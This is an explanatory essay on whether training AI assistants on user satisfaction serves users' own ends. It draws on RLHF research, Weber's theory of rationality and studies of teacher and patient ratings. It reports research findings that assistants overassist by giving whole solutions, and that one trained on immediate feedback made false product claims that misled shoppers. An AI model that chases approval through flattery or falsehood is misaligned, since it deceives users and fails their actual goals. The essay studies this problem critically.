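# Does optimizing AI assistants for user satisfaction erode the ends users hold?

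## What do satisfaction and a user's own ends mean here?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language and does tasks for the person who asks. Companies train these programs partly on human judgments about which answers are better, and they can also track other signs that customers are satisfied, such as how quickly people get a result and whether they come back. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues grant in *Position* (2026) that this method works well when a person can judge success on the spot, as with a clear explanation or working code. They object that people now also ask assistants for help with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer someone wants to hear can differ from the answer that serves them best.

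It is harder to say whether that difference does users much harm, and whether training on satisfaction causes it, partly because people use the key words loosely. An end is what a person is trying to achieve or live by, as distinct from what pleases them in the moment. Satisfaction covers several different things, which an example helps to distinguish.

### A student and a deadline

Suppose a student wants to become a good writer. The night before a deadline, she has written nothing and asks an assistant for a finished essay. A minute later she has a competent one, and she clicks the thumbs-up button. She hands the essay in and comes back the following week with her next assignment.

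The thumbs-up is an approval signal, a judgment that a user or a paid rater makes of a response on receiving it. The minute she spent instead of an evening is a convenience signal, which measures how little time or effort a result took. Her return the next week is an engagement signal, a measure of use such as time spent, messages sent or repeat visits. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. In her case, all three look good even though her writing has not improved.

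Engagement, convenience and approval need not move together. Suppose the assistant had offered an outline, asked what she wanted to argue, and commented on her drafts until three in the morning. The session would have had more messages and lasted longer, so engagement would have risen while convenience fell sharply. Her approval could have risen or fallen. A company can also choose one kind of signal for the sake of another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers working on Meta's assistant chose the "Love" reaction as a training signal because, of the reactions they compared, it correlated most strongly with users still being active in their second week. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimize for user benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on site.

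Students do make requests like hers, though many ask for less. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) watched 77 students write with ChatGPT. The students' requests ranged from asking for opinions on the topic to handing over the entire task.

Any claim that the assistant failed the student has to start from what she wanted, because the same essay could serve someone else well. A classmate with no interest in writing, who needs the credit to graduate and would stand by the choice ten years later, could send the same request, get the same essay and leave the same three signals behind. Leaving aside the college's rules on cheating, the essay would serve the classmate's end. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, accepts reliance that a person would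 endorse on reflection. It gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to code, but it treats the situation differently once a person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar allowance for lost skills. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill, but not necessarily any power to live by their values.

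### How choices between answers train an assistant

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can continue an essay but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the training that comes next, for an OpenAI system called InstructGPT.

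First, paid contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Then the contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same request and ranked them. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the preference model (engineers more often call it a reward model), which reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number r. The numbers get their meaning from the choices. For two answers A and B to one request, the model treats the chance that a rater prefers A as

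P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, raters should prefer each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps fit the raters' choices.

In the last step the assistant answered new requests, the preference model scored each answer, and an algorithm changed the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors. No person judged the answers at this stage, so the score served as a proxy for the raters' judgments, which were themselves a proxy for the users'.

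If 73 in 100 raters prefer a finished essay to an outline followed by three good questions as an answer to the student's request, the preference model learns a gap of about one point, and the assistant then learns to favor finished essays for similar requests. The raters' choice is reasonable, since the request was for an essay and only one of the answers was an essay. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user intended, but acknowledged that the contractors were not the users, could misread them, and could not see the context in which anyone would use an answer. The roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The paper also notes that the customer who builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on it, which the people themselves may not want.

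Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes methods that train the assistant directly on the recorded choices, without a separate preference model. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behavior, although human feedback remains central. This makes it harder to assign blame for an assistant's behavior. An assistant that provides finished essays may do so because raters liked them, because the contractors' sample answers were complete, or because a specification required it to follow instructions.

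### What she approves, does, says and would endorse

At least four things could indicate what the student wants: her approval at one in the morning, her behavior (she pastes the essay and comes back), the goal she states when asked (to write well), and her reflective endorsement. Reflective endorsement means what she would approve of after thinking it over with relevant information and enough time, for example once she had seen her own unaided exam essay and knew what other kinds of help she could have had.

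Ratings and behavior are appealing measures largely because they are easy to collect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a person who keeps asking for direct answers while learning a new subject, and warns that ratings, rephrased questions and conversation length may track immediate satisfaction but diverge from stated goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor target in itself.

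However, we can't simply rank the four from worst to best and trust the top one. People sometimes state goals because the goals sound admirable, and if a student says she wants to write but has avoided it for three years, her behavior may be a better guide to what she wants than her words. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes what a person instructs, intends, prefers and values, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Even if people have settled reflective wants, reflective endorsement depends on when it is judged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person still supports the course events took, according to the preferences they hold at some later time T. The student is glad of the essay the morning after the deadline, but she may regret it at the end of term, in an exam hall without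 the assistant, and be glad again five years later, having given up writing. If the assistant helped cause her to give up, that last endorsement is weak evidence that it served her well.

### Divergence, shortfall and change of ends

The worry about training on satisfaction breaks into three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Divergence is the claim that what earns approval differs from what serves the user's ends. For the student, it holds if she or a rater prefers the finished essay even though the outline would do more for her writing. Testing it requires judging the same answers on both how much people like them and how well they serve an end. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *LLMs as Oracles*. They showed 198 people pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer in each pair came from an ordinary model and tended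 to give a judgment, while the other came from a version of that model trained further to help people reach their own. Participants who were asked only which answer they preferred chose the second kind 46% of the time. A separate group, asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, chose it 53% of the time.

A seven-point shift can reverse a small majority, but it is not large. The researchers also supplied the end, so we cannot tell from the result how many participants already wanted to reason for themselves. Both groups judged answers by appearance, and an answer that looks as though it would help someone think may not do so.

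Shortfall is the claim that users do worse by their own ends than they would with a differently trained assistant. The student suffers a shortfall if her unaided writing at the end of term is worse than it would have been with an assistant trained on, for example, how well its users later wrote alone. Divergence makes a shortfall more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because she might ask for comments on a draft instead of an essay, or other parts of the training might outweigh the raters' preference for finished work. Evidence for shortfall therefore has to compare outcomes with the ends users held before they started using the assistant.

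Change of ends is the claim that the user's ends are replaced, or stop guiding what the user does. By spring the student may say that she cares about getting essays done and no longer about writing them well. Or she may still say that she wants to write, but no longer make any choices that reflect that wish. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes one route, in which an assistant causes subtle shifts in behavior that reduce a person's control over the course of their life. Taking a shortcut one night would not show that her ends had changed, since people with firm ambitions take shortcuts too. To support the claim, researchers would have to record people's ends and choices over months. They would also need a comparison group, because ends change for ordinary reasons, which *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says include aging, shifts in personality and new circumstances. A change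 of ends is not automatically a loss, since some students give up on becoming writers because they have found something they like better.

### Assistant against no assistant, or one training target against another

Much of the experimental evidence compares people who have an assistant with people who do not, and the results are mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they did worse unaided and were more likely to give up. But in *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practiced writing with an AI tool improved more on a writing test a day later than people who practiced without one, and with less effort.

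Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran the trial closest to the student's situation. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. A week later, when no one could use AI, that group scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a knowledge test than the other group, which averaged 50%, and wrote somewhat better essays. The students who mainly had AI do the work for them were an exception. They handed in better essays on the first day but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. This resembles the student's case, but these students were few (9% of those who used AI), and they chose how to use it, so they may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

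Even if all these trials agreed, they would not settle whether optimizing for satisfaction does harm. Suppose students score 50 on an unaided test after working alone, 54 after working with today's assistant, and 60 after working with one trained toward a different target. Today's assistant helps, but six points less than the other would. Now suppose the scores are 50, 45 and 45. Today's assistant hurts, but the choice of training target is not the cause, and an answer key or an obliging friend might have done the same damage. A trial with only the first two groups can show whether today's assistant helps or hurts, but not whether a different training target would have changed the scores.

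In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models watched a simulated student work through problems and decided when to step in. The models intervened in 90% of cases, on average after less than a fifth of the student's reasoning, and they tended to give whole solutions where human participants gave hints. This fits the idea that training rewards quick success, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it does not show that training caused the behavior.

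In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when evaluators gave feedback. They trained two versions of the same small model to advise shoppers, one on feedback given straight after the conversation and the other on feedback given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. Their immediate ratings on a five-point scale were almost identical, 3.74 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether they had got what they needed, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, were 64% and 23%.

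This is the right kind of comparison, and the result is striking within its setting, since approval at the time of the conversation barely differed between the two versions. But the setting is narrow. A larger language model played the evaluator during training, and the researchers assigned each shopper a requirement. Much of the damage also came from false statements about products, which the shoppers discovered minutes later, whereas nobody lied to the student about her essay. To run a comparable trial for students like her, researchers would train two assistants from the same model toward different targets, assign them at random to students who had said at the outset what they wanted from the course, and read what those students could write alone at the end of term.

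## What does Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality explain?

A company can calculate carefully and still serve people badly. In the shopping trial by Liang and colleagues, both assistants learned from numerical feedback, but one served buyers much worse. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used "formal rationality" for how thoroughly people calculate and "substantive rationality" for how well the results serve some purpose. He was writing about whole economies, and writers on AI have since borrowed his terms, sometimes with different meanings.

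### Calculation and provision

Weber defined both terms in the chapter on economic action that follows *The Fundamental Concepts of Sociology* in the 1947 English translation of his work. Formal rationality is the extent to which quantitative calculation is technically possible in an economy and people actually use it. Substantive rationality is the degree to which economic activity adequately provides a given group of people with goods, judged by some set of ultimate values, "no matter what they may be."

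A household that lives on its own grain, timber and labor and uses no money can tell whether it has more grain than last year. It has no exact way to tell whether more grain and less timber leaves it better off, and after a bad harvest it has to work out again what to use for what. Money puts everything on one scale. Weber considered this an achievement because a firm that keeps money accounts can find out which of its parts are wasting resources. He thought that anyone counting only physical quantities could do so in very simple cases at best.

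However, Weber also held that the most complete money accounts reveal "nothing whatever about the nature of the real provision" for a group's needs. His example is the countryside around Rome, where large-scale extensive farming paid well enough for everyone involved. The profits had nothing to do with whether this was the best use of the land for supplying the population.

### Needs with no money behind them

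Weber explains the gap by pointing out that a firm that calculates its profits responds to effective demand, which means wants backed by the money to pay. Suppose a pharmacy has one course of a medicine left, and a very sick man cannot afford it but a mildly sick man can. The pharmacist who sells to the second man has made no accounting mistake. What a market economy produces therefore depends on how income is distributed, and Weber says that formal calculation does not assess whether that distribution is good.

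Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* gives an example of the same substitution from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The study examined a widely used algorithm that decided which patients should get extra care. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting costs more accurately would only have reproduced this error more reliably.

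In the training of assistants, the ability to leave a signal plays the role that purchasing power plays in Weber's account. A user's end affects training only if someone expresses it in a form the developer records. The student's wish for a finished essay at one in the morning leads to a click, but her wish to write well leaves no record. Weber's gap is mostly between rich and poor people, whereas hers is between two wants of the same person. Training also has a gap between people, because a few dozen paid raters may count for more than thousands of users who never rate anything.

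### The pair it is often confused with

Weber also distinguished two kinds of individual action. In instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against each other. In value-rational (*wertrational*) action, a person does something for its own sake, out of a conscious belief in its absolute value, whatever its prospects of success. Elwell, in *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*, treats "formal rationality" as the English name for the first and "substantive rationality" as the name for the second. EBSCO's reference article *Weber and Rational Society* notes that people sometimes call instrumental rationality "formal-procedural." Jon Elster, in his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), warns against conflating the two pairs. On his reading, "formal" and "substantive" describe institutions, while "instrumental" and "value-rational"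 describe what individuals do.

In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Kalberg (1980) identified four types of rationality in Weber's main comparative works. The last column below applies each type to the student and her assistant.

| Type | What people do | Kind of action it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Choose the handiest means to their everyday interests | Instrumental | The student asks for an essay because it is due in the morning |
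| Theoretical | Make sense of the world through abstract concepts | None directly, since it is a way of thinking | A researcher develops a theory of what makes help useful |
| Substantive | Order their actions by a cluster of values | Value-rational | The student judges help by whether it makes her a better writer |
| Formal | Calculate by general rules that apply to everyone | Instrumental | The developer trains the assistant by one scoring procedure |

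The student and the developer both act instrumentally, but the student's shortcut is practical and involves no accounting, while the developer calculates. Instrumental action therefore can't be the same thing as formal rationality.

Motives also vary within a single formal system. In Kalberg's example, 19th-century Prussian officials followed the rules of their offices because they believed in duty, while officials elsewhere followed similar rules out of habit or to keep their jobs. Similarly, a contractor who ranks answers conscientiously and one who does it only for the money both supply rankings that a developer can compute with.

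Kalberg and Elster disagree about substantive rationality in a way that affects how we should judge an assistant. Kalberg derives it from value-rational action, which disregards success. Elster says that substantively rational institutions are guided by consequences. Weber's definition for economies is closer to Elster's view because it concerns how well people are actually provided for. On that reading, we should judge the assistant by how well the student eventually writes. But Weber adds that people can also object to the means themselves on ethical or aesthetic grounds. If the student thinks that a writer should write her own sentences, the finished essay conflicts with that value even if she later writes well.

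### From money to the preference score

Other writers have applied Weber's ideas to AI. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) treats the use of AI to optimize tax policy as a case of Weber's rationalization, in which rules based on logic and efficiency replace beliefs based on tradition. Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024), in *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias*, use the distinction between formal and substantive rationality itself. They argue that algorithms evaluate categories of data mechanically, by mathematical optimization, and so make poor decisions where context matters, even when the data are largely free of bias. Because their argument is about how algorithms process data, applying the distinction to users' ends takes some further steps.

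The preference model's score serves part of the purpose in training that money serves in a firm, by putting different kinds of things on a common scale. No algorithm can adjust an assistant toward "better" answers until someone has put an essay, an outline and a set of questions on the same scale. The score allows fewer comparisons than money does, though, because only the differences between answers to the same request count. Adding ten points to every possible answer to the student's request would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether she would have done better to make a different request, such as asking for comments on a draft.

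The score is supposed to represent the student's ends, but it leaves out much of the information about them. A rater who finds the essay slightly better than the outline makes the same choice as one who finds it far better. The score also omits raters' reasons, so a vote for good argument looks the same as a vote for length. One exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to work out how to detect a preference model that rewards wordiness instead of correctness. If raters judge an answer on the spot, their ratings can't reflect what the student writes alone in an exam three months later.

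Some such things could enter a score. Weber's definition covers both the calculation that is possible and the calculation people actually do, and developers could calculate more than they do now. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalizes six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. For each kind, it defines the options a person can choose from and a rule that translates the choice into behavior a reward model can learn from. With corrections, a writing teacher could change the assistant's answer instead of only ranking it, and a developer willing to wait could score the exam essay as well.

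The calculation still wouldn't determine what to count. Someone has to decide whether the exam essay should earn points for originality or for clean grammar, and how much a term of misery should weigh against either. Weber says formal calculation alone can't measure substantive rationality, because the measurement always refers to the content of some end. A developer can't justify choosing a standard by turning it into numbers.

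### Can the two part, or must they?

By Weber's definitions, formal and substantive rationality measure different things, so one can rise while the other falls, or both can rise together. Weber goes further and says that their requirements always conflict in principle, however often they coincide in practice. His reasons concern economies. Markets follow purchasing power, and a planned economy that tried to meet needs directly would have to give up the money accounting that makes precise calculation possible.

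A developer faces a milder version of this trade-off. Developers can collect thousands of ratings within seconds, while evidence about a student's unaided writing takes months to gather and covers fewer people. Her end is therefore harder to measure, which gives developers a reason to neglect it, but measuring it would not be self-defeating. In the shopping trial, both versions learned from numbers, including the one that served buyers better, so calculation alone can't explain the difference between them.

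More calculation also clearly helps in some cases. Scoring is part of how a raw language model learns to do what users ask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes training reasoning models on results that a program can check, such as correct final answers and passed tests. For someone who simply wants working code, passing a good set of tests is close to the end itself. Weber wrote that if the standard is a minimum subsistence for the largest possible population, the experience of recent decades suggested that formal and substantive rationality coincided to a relatively high degree.

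How often formal and substantive rationality diverge is an empirical question that lists of failures can't answer. Jemielniak argues that AI frequently makes organizations' decisions less rational, and supports this with cases such as the health program and automated welfare systems that turned away people who clearly qualified. These cases show that the gap can be serious, but we can't tell how common it is without knowing how many similar systems worked well. Institutions that rely on scores offer a broader record, including what Nguyen calls value capture, but we would need to count the successes there too.

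The comparison with an economy has limits. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that machine-learning algorithms resemble bureaucracies in sorting people and things into categories, and markets in adjusting to what people do. But the feedback works differently from prices. A buyer knowingly gives up money, whereas a user gives up nothing by clicking thumbs-up and may not know that a company is counting her return visits. The company also decides what the algorithm maximizes, while nobody sets the goal of a whole market. Weber's reasons for expecting lasting conflict therefore apply less strongly to a developer, who can choose a different target and train again.

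In Weber's account, bureaucracies handle cases by general rules and disregard the person. Farrell and Fourcade point out that machine learning discards much less information about people than the old filing systems did. An assistant can take even more into account, because the student can tell it that she wants to learn to write. It may then offer an outline, so its help can suit her goal even if its training signal was crude.

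### Whose values?

"Substantive" sounds like praise, so a critic could use the term to condemn any assistant that fails to promote the critic's own values. Weber's definition doesn't prevent this, because he says the number of possible standards is indefinite. His examples include social equality, the preservation of class distinctions and the power of a state to wage war. Kalberg calls this radical perspectivism. A hedonist and an ascetic each consider the other's life irrational, and Weber supplies no neutral standard for judging between them.

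Weber's list also includes hedonistic standards. If the standard is pleasure in the moment, an assistant that delights the student at one in the morning is substantively rational, and training on approval has the right aim. Anyone who objects that satisfaction is "merely formal" therefore has to say what the assistant ought to serve instead.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to meet a more demanding standard by reasoning about which ends are good. They deny that a machine is really intelligent if it efficiently satisfies pointless human wishes. On that view, an assistant might have to ask whether the classmate who only wants the credit has a worthwhile aim. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, observes that philosophers agree little about which ends substantive rationality requires,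 and suggests that developers aim at something less disputed.

The standard here is the user's own ends, because the question is whether training on satisfaction fails users as they themselves would judge it. But some people have cruel or self-destructive ends, and an assistant that served those ends well would meet this standard, so the standard can't be the only thing a developer cares about.

The standard can also change while we are using it. Weber noticed that businesses "awaken" and "direct" wants as well as respond to them, and he counted the creation of new wants among the essential traits of a capitalist economy. An assistant that changed the student's ends in this way could look excellent when judged by her new ones.

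Finally, Weber defines substantive rationality relative to a given group of people, and users do not share one set of ends, as the student and her classmate show. An assistant therefore has no single degree of substantive rationality. A developer who reports that it serves its users well on average may be describing mostly users like the classmate and overlooking those who, like the student, wanted to learn.

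## What happened in schools, hospitals and universities judged by scores?

Universities and hospitals measured satisfaction long before AI companies did. Students rate their professors, patients rate their doctors, and administrators use the ratings when deciding promotions and pay. These ratings are approval signals, much like the student's thumbs-up. Institutions have collected them for decades, so researchers can compare them with later outcomes, such as students' grades in the next course or patients' deaths over the next few years.

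### Professors' ratings and their students' later grades

At most universities it is hard to find out whether highly rated professors teach better. Students choose their own professors, and professors write and mark their own exams, so a popular professor may simply attract stronger students or give higher grades. The US Air Force Academy avoids most of these problems. The registrar randomly assigns students to sections of required courses, and everyone who teaches a course uses the same syllabus and exam. Calculus professors divide the marking by question, so one marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. All students must take further courses in mathematics and engineering, so those who had a bad calculus professor can't avoid the consequences.

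Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They estimated each introductory calculus professor's effect on students' grades in that course and on the same students' grades in the later courses that build on it. They then compared both effects with the professor's average student ratings.

Professors whose students did better in calculus tended to get higher ratings, but those whose students did better in the later courses tended to get lower ones. In Carrell and West's rankings of the professors, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus grades and −0.31 with the effect on later grades (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). The professor who ranked last for later grades had the sixth-best ratings.

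These results are less decisive than they may sound. The negative relation with later grades appeared on all six rating questions in the main results, but it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level on only three. The six questions were also about the same professors, so they are far from six independent tests. The differences in learning were small too. A professor one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later grades by only about 5% of the standard deviation of grades. An earlier version of the paper covered more subjects, and there Carrell and West made the weaker claim that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement, rather than that higher ratings went with lower achievement.

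The calculus exam, an objective test, was no better than the ratings at identifying professors who helped students later. The estimated relation between a professor's effect on calculus grades and effect on later performance was slightly negative, but too weak to distinguish from zero. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students, but better afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance, while the others taught more broadly. They had no record of what happened in the classrooms, so this remains a guess. If it is right, replacing ratings with tests at the end of the same course would not have helped the academy identify its best teachers.

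All of the professors worked under the same rating system, so we can't tell whether the ratings made anyone teach worse. The study is evidence of divergence, as the first section defines it. Showing that the ratings caused a shortfall would require comparing professors whose careers depended on ratings with professors whose careers didn't.

### Learning that feels like failure

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested one possible reason why students might give lower ratings to teaching that helps them more. They studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they divided each class at random into two groups for two sessions. In the lecture version, the instructor gave a polished presentation and solved the sample problems while the students took notes. In the active version,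 the students first tried to solve the problems in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solutions. The groups switched methods for the second session. The handouts were identical, and the instructors had not seen the tests.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a short test after the active sessions than after the lectures. But they rated the active sessions 0.56 standard deviations lower on questions about how much they had learned, how effective the instructor was and whether they wanted all their physics courses taught this way.

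The researchers then interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active sessions disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues offer three explanations. A fluent lecture gives listeners a false sense of understanding, beginners are bad at judging their own learning, and students unused to struggling in class take it as a sign that they aren't learning. The second explanation has some support, since students who knew more physics beforehand had a sense of how much they had learned that matched their test scores more closely.

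This was a cleaner comparison than the one at the Air Force Academy, but it covered a much shorter period. The tests had 12 multiple-choice questions and came at the end of class, so they don't measure how much students remembered a month later.

Studies of other classes have found both similar and opposite results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. The students were not randomly assigned, so the classes may have differed in other ways. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 146 second-year medical students, closely modeled on the Harvard one. Active sessions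 raised their test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and their feeling of learning by 0.56. The Harvard trial found an equally large change in the feeling of learning, but in the opposite direction.

Several things could explain the difference. The medical students had already worked in teams during their first year. They had only a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer, which may have spared them the long confusion that the physics students disliked. They were also further along in their education and may have been better judges of what they had learned. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations, but it shows that people don't always dislike help that makes them work.

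People's reactions to such help may also change once they know what to expect. At the start of another physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk on why active classes work and why they can feel as if they don't. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group, and some students might have changed their minds anyway after seeing their own results. Either way, a developer who collected ratings from the same students in the first and last weeks might have gotten quite different ratings.

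### Do satisfied patients fare worse?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported a more alarming result about medicine. It used a national survey that followed 51,946 American adults for two years each. In the first year, people said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and other differences.

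In the second year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. The researchers could check for deaths among 36,428 people, over an average of 3.9 years. In that group, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

Fenton and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would worry anyone who trains an assistant on approval. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good. Doctors who agree have more satisfied patients, but some of those patients are harmed by treatment they didn't need. The paper cites earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for recent back pain.

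However, the study was observational, and illness could explain the link between satisfaction and death. Sick people often see more of their doctors and may be more grateful to them, and they are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for illness as well as they could. When they excluded patients who reported both poor health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

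An overlapping team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They studied 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within the two years of the survey. When the researchers adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar characteristics, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the odds of dying were 57% higher in the most satisfied quarter. This link held for women but not for men.

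So satisfied patients died more often only when compared with people who had reported similar health. This could happen without any doctor doing harm if some people give generous answers to every question. A woman who describes her failing health as "very good" may well describe her doctor the same way, and the adjustment then compares her with women who really are in very good health. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used two years of the same survey, did find that people who reported better health were more satisfied. Jerant and colleagues also suspect that some characteristic of the satisfied women explains the result. But adjusting for chronic illnesses and use of health care did not weaken the link between satisfaction and death, so needless treatment also remains a possible explanation.

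In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested the suggested mechanism more directly. They objected to earlier studies that took ratings and outcomes from the same patients, because a patient's temperament or illness can affect both. They used insurance claims to measure how much needless care each doctor's patients received, such as brain scans for ordinary headaches or prostate cancer tests for men over 75. They took the ratings from a separate and much smaller sample of the same doctor's patients. The study covered 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals.

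The doctors whose patients received the most needless care did not have the best ratings. The researchers sorted the doctors into ten groups by how much needless care their patients received, and on most questions the average ratings of any two groups differed by less than 0.06 points out of 10. The exception was waiting time, on which the groups with more needless care did worse. These averages don't show what happens when a patient demands a particular drug and the doctor refuses, and doctors may give in to such demands because they fear a bad rating, whether or not the fear is justified. But the averages make it unlikely that doctors in general can raise their scores by ordering more needless care.

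Other studies have linked satisfaction to good care. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites work by Boulding and colleagues that linked satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, another review, describes a study by Tsai and colleagues of patients who had major operations, such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, paid $2,698 less on average for those treated at hospitals with high satisfaction scores. The health charity Picker, in *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety*, reports that 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023 suggest positive but inconsistent links between patient experience and safety.

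These are correlations too. A well-run hospital may both please its patients and prevent infections, without either causing the other. A high score is still useful to someone choosing a hospital, as long as it goes with good care. But a hospital trying to raise its score could do so by improving its parking, without reducing infections.

Overall, the medical evidence that satisfaction misleads is weaker than the evidence from teaching. Part of the reason may be that patients can judge much of what the surveys cover. They know better than anyone whether a doctor explained things in a way they could understand, and being listened to and respected is part of what many patients want from a doctor. Ratings on those questions are close to a direct measure of what patients want, but they are a much worse measure of whether a patient needed a scan.

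### Law schools and their applicants

A satisfaction score collects many people's judgments of what they received, whereas a ranking gives many people one judgment before they choose. In *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined what happened to American legal education after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank law schools. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen bases much of his argument about scores on their book. In *Value Capture* (2024), he writes that no such ranking had existed before, and that schools had pursued different missions. Some trained academic lawyers, some trained corporate lawyers, and some served their local communities or groups with few lawyers of their own. Applicants had to learn about these differences by reading, visiting and asking around, which made many of them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted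 to be.

The ranking formula did not count most of this. It depended chiefly on the grades and test scores of incoming students and on how many graduates found jobs, so admitting a promising local applicant with a low test score counted against a school's rank. Schools that fell in the ranking quickly lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools gave up their distinctive missions and reorganized their admissions and teaching around the formula.

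Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the applicants. A dean who still believes in serving the neighborhood, but pursues rank because she needs donations to keep the school open, is responding to an incentive. Her values may not have changed, and she could act on them again if the magazine stopped publishing the ranking. Some applicants were in a similar position, since employers also look at a school's rank. But Espeland and Sauder found that most applicants seemed to care about rank itself. They assumed that the aim was to get into the best school, and that the best school was the one ranked highest.

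The evidence about the applicants is harder to interpret than the evidence about the schools, because nobody can look up whether a person wants rank for its own sake the way they can look up a school's admissions policy. Espeland and Sauder drew on what applicants wrote to each other online. People who discuss law school admissions online are probably more preoccupied with rank than most applicants, and someone who asks for the best school that will take her may be thinking about jobs without saying so. It would help to know which applicants would still care about rank if employers stopped caring about it, since they would be the ones who had come to value rank for itself and not just for their careers.

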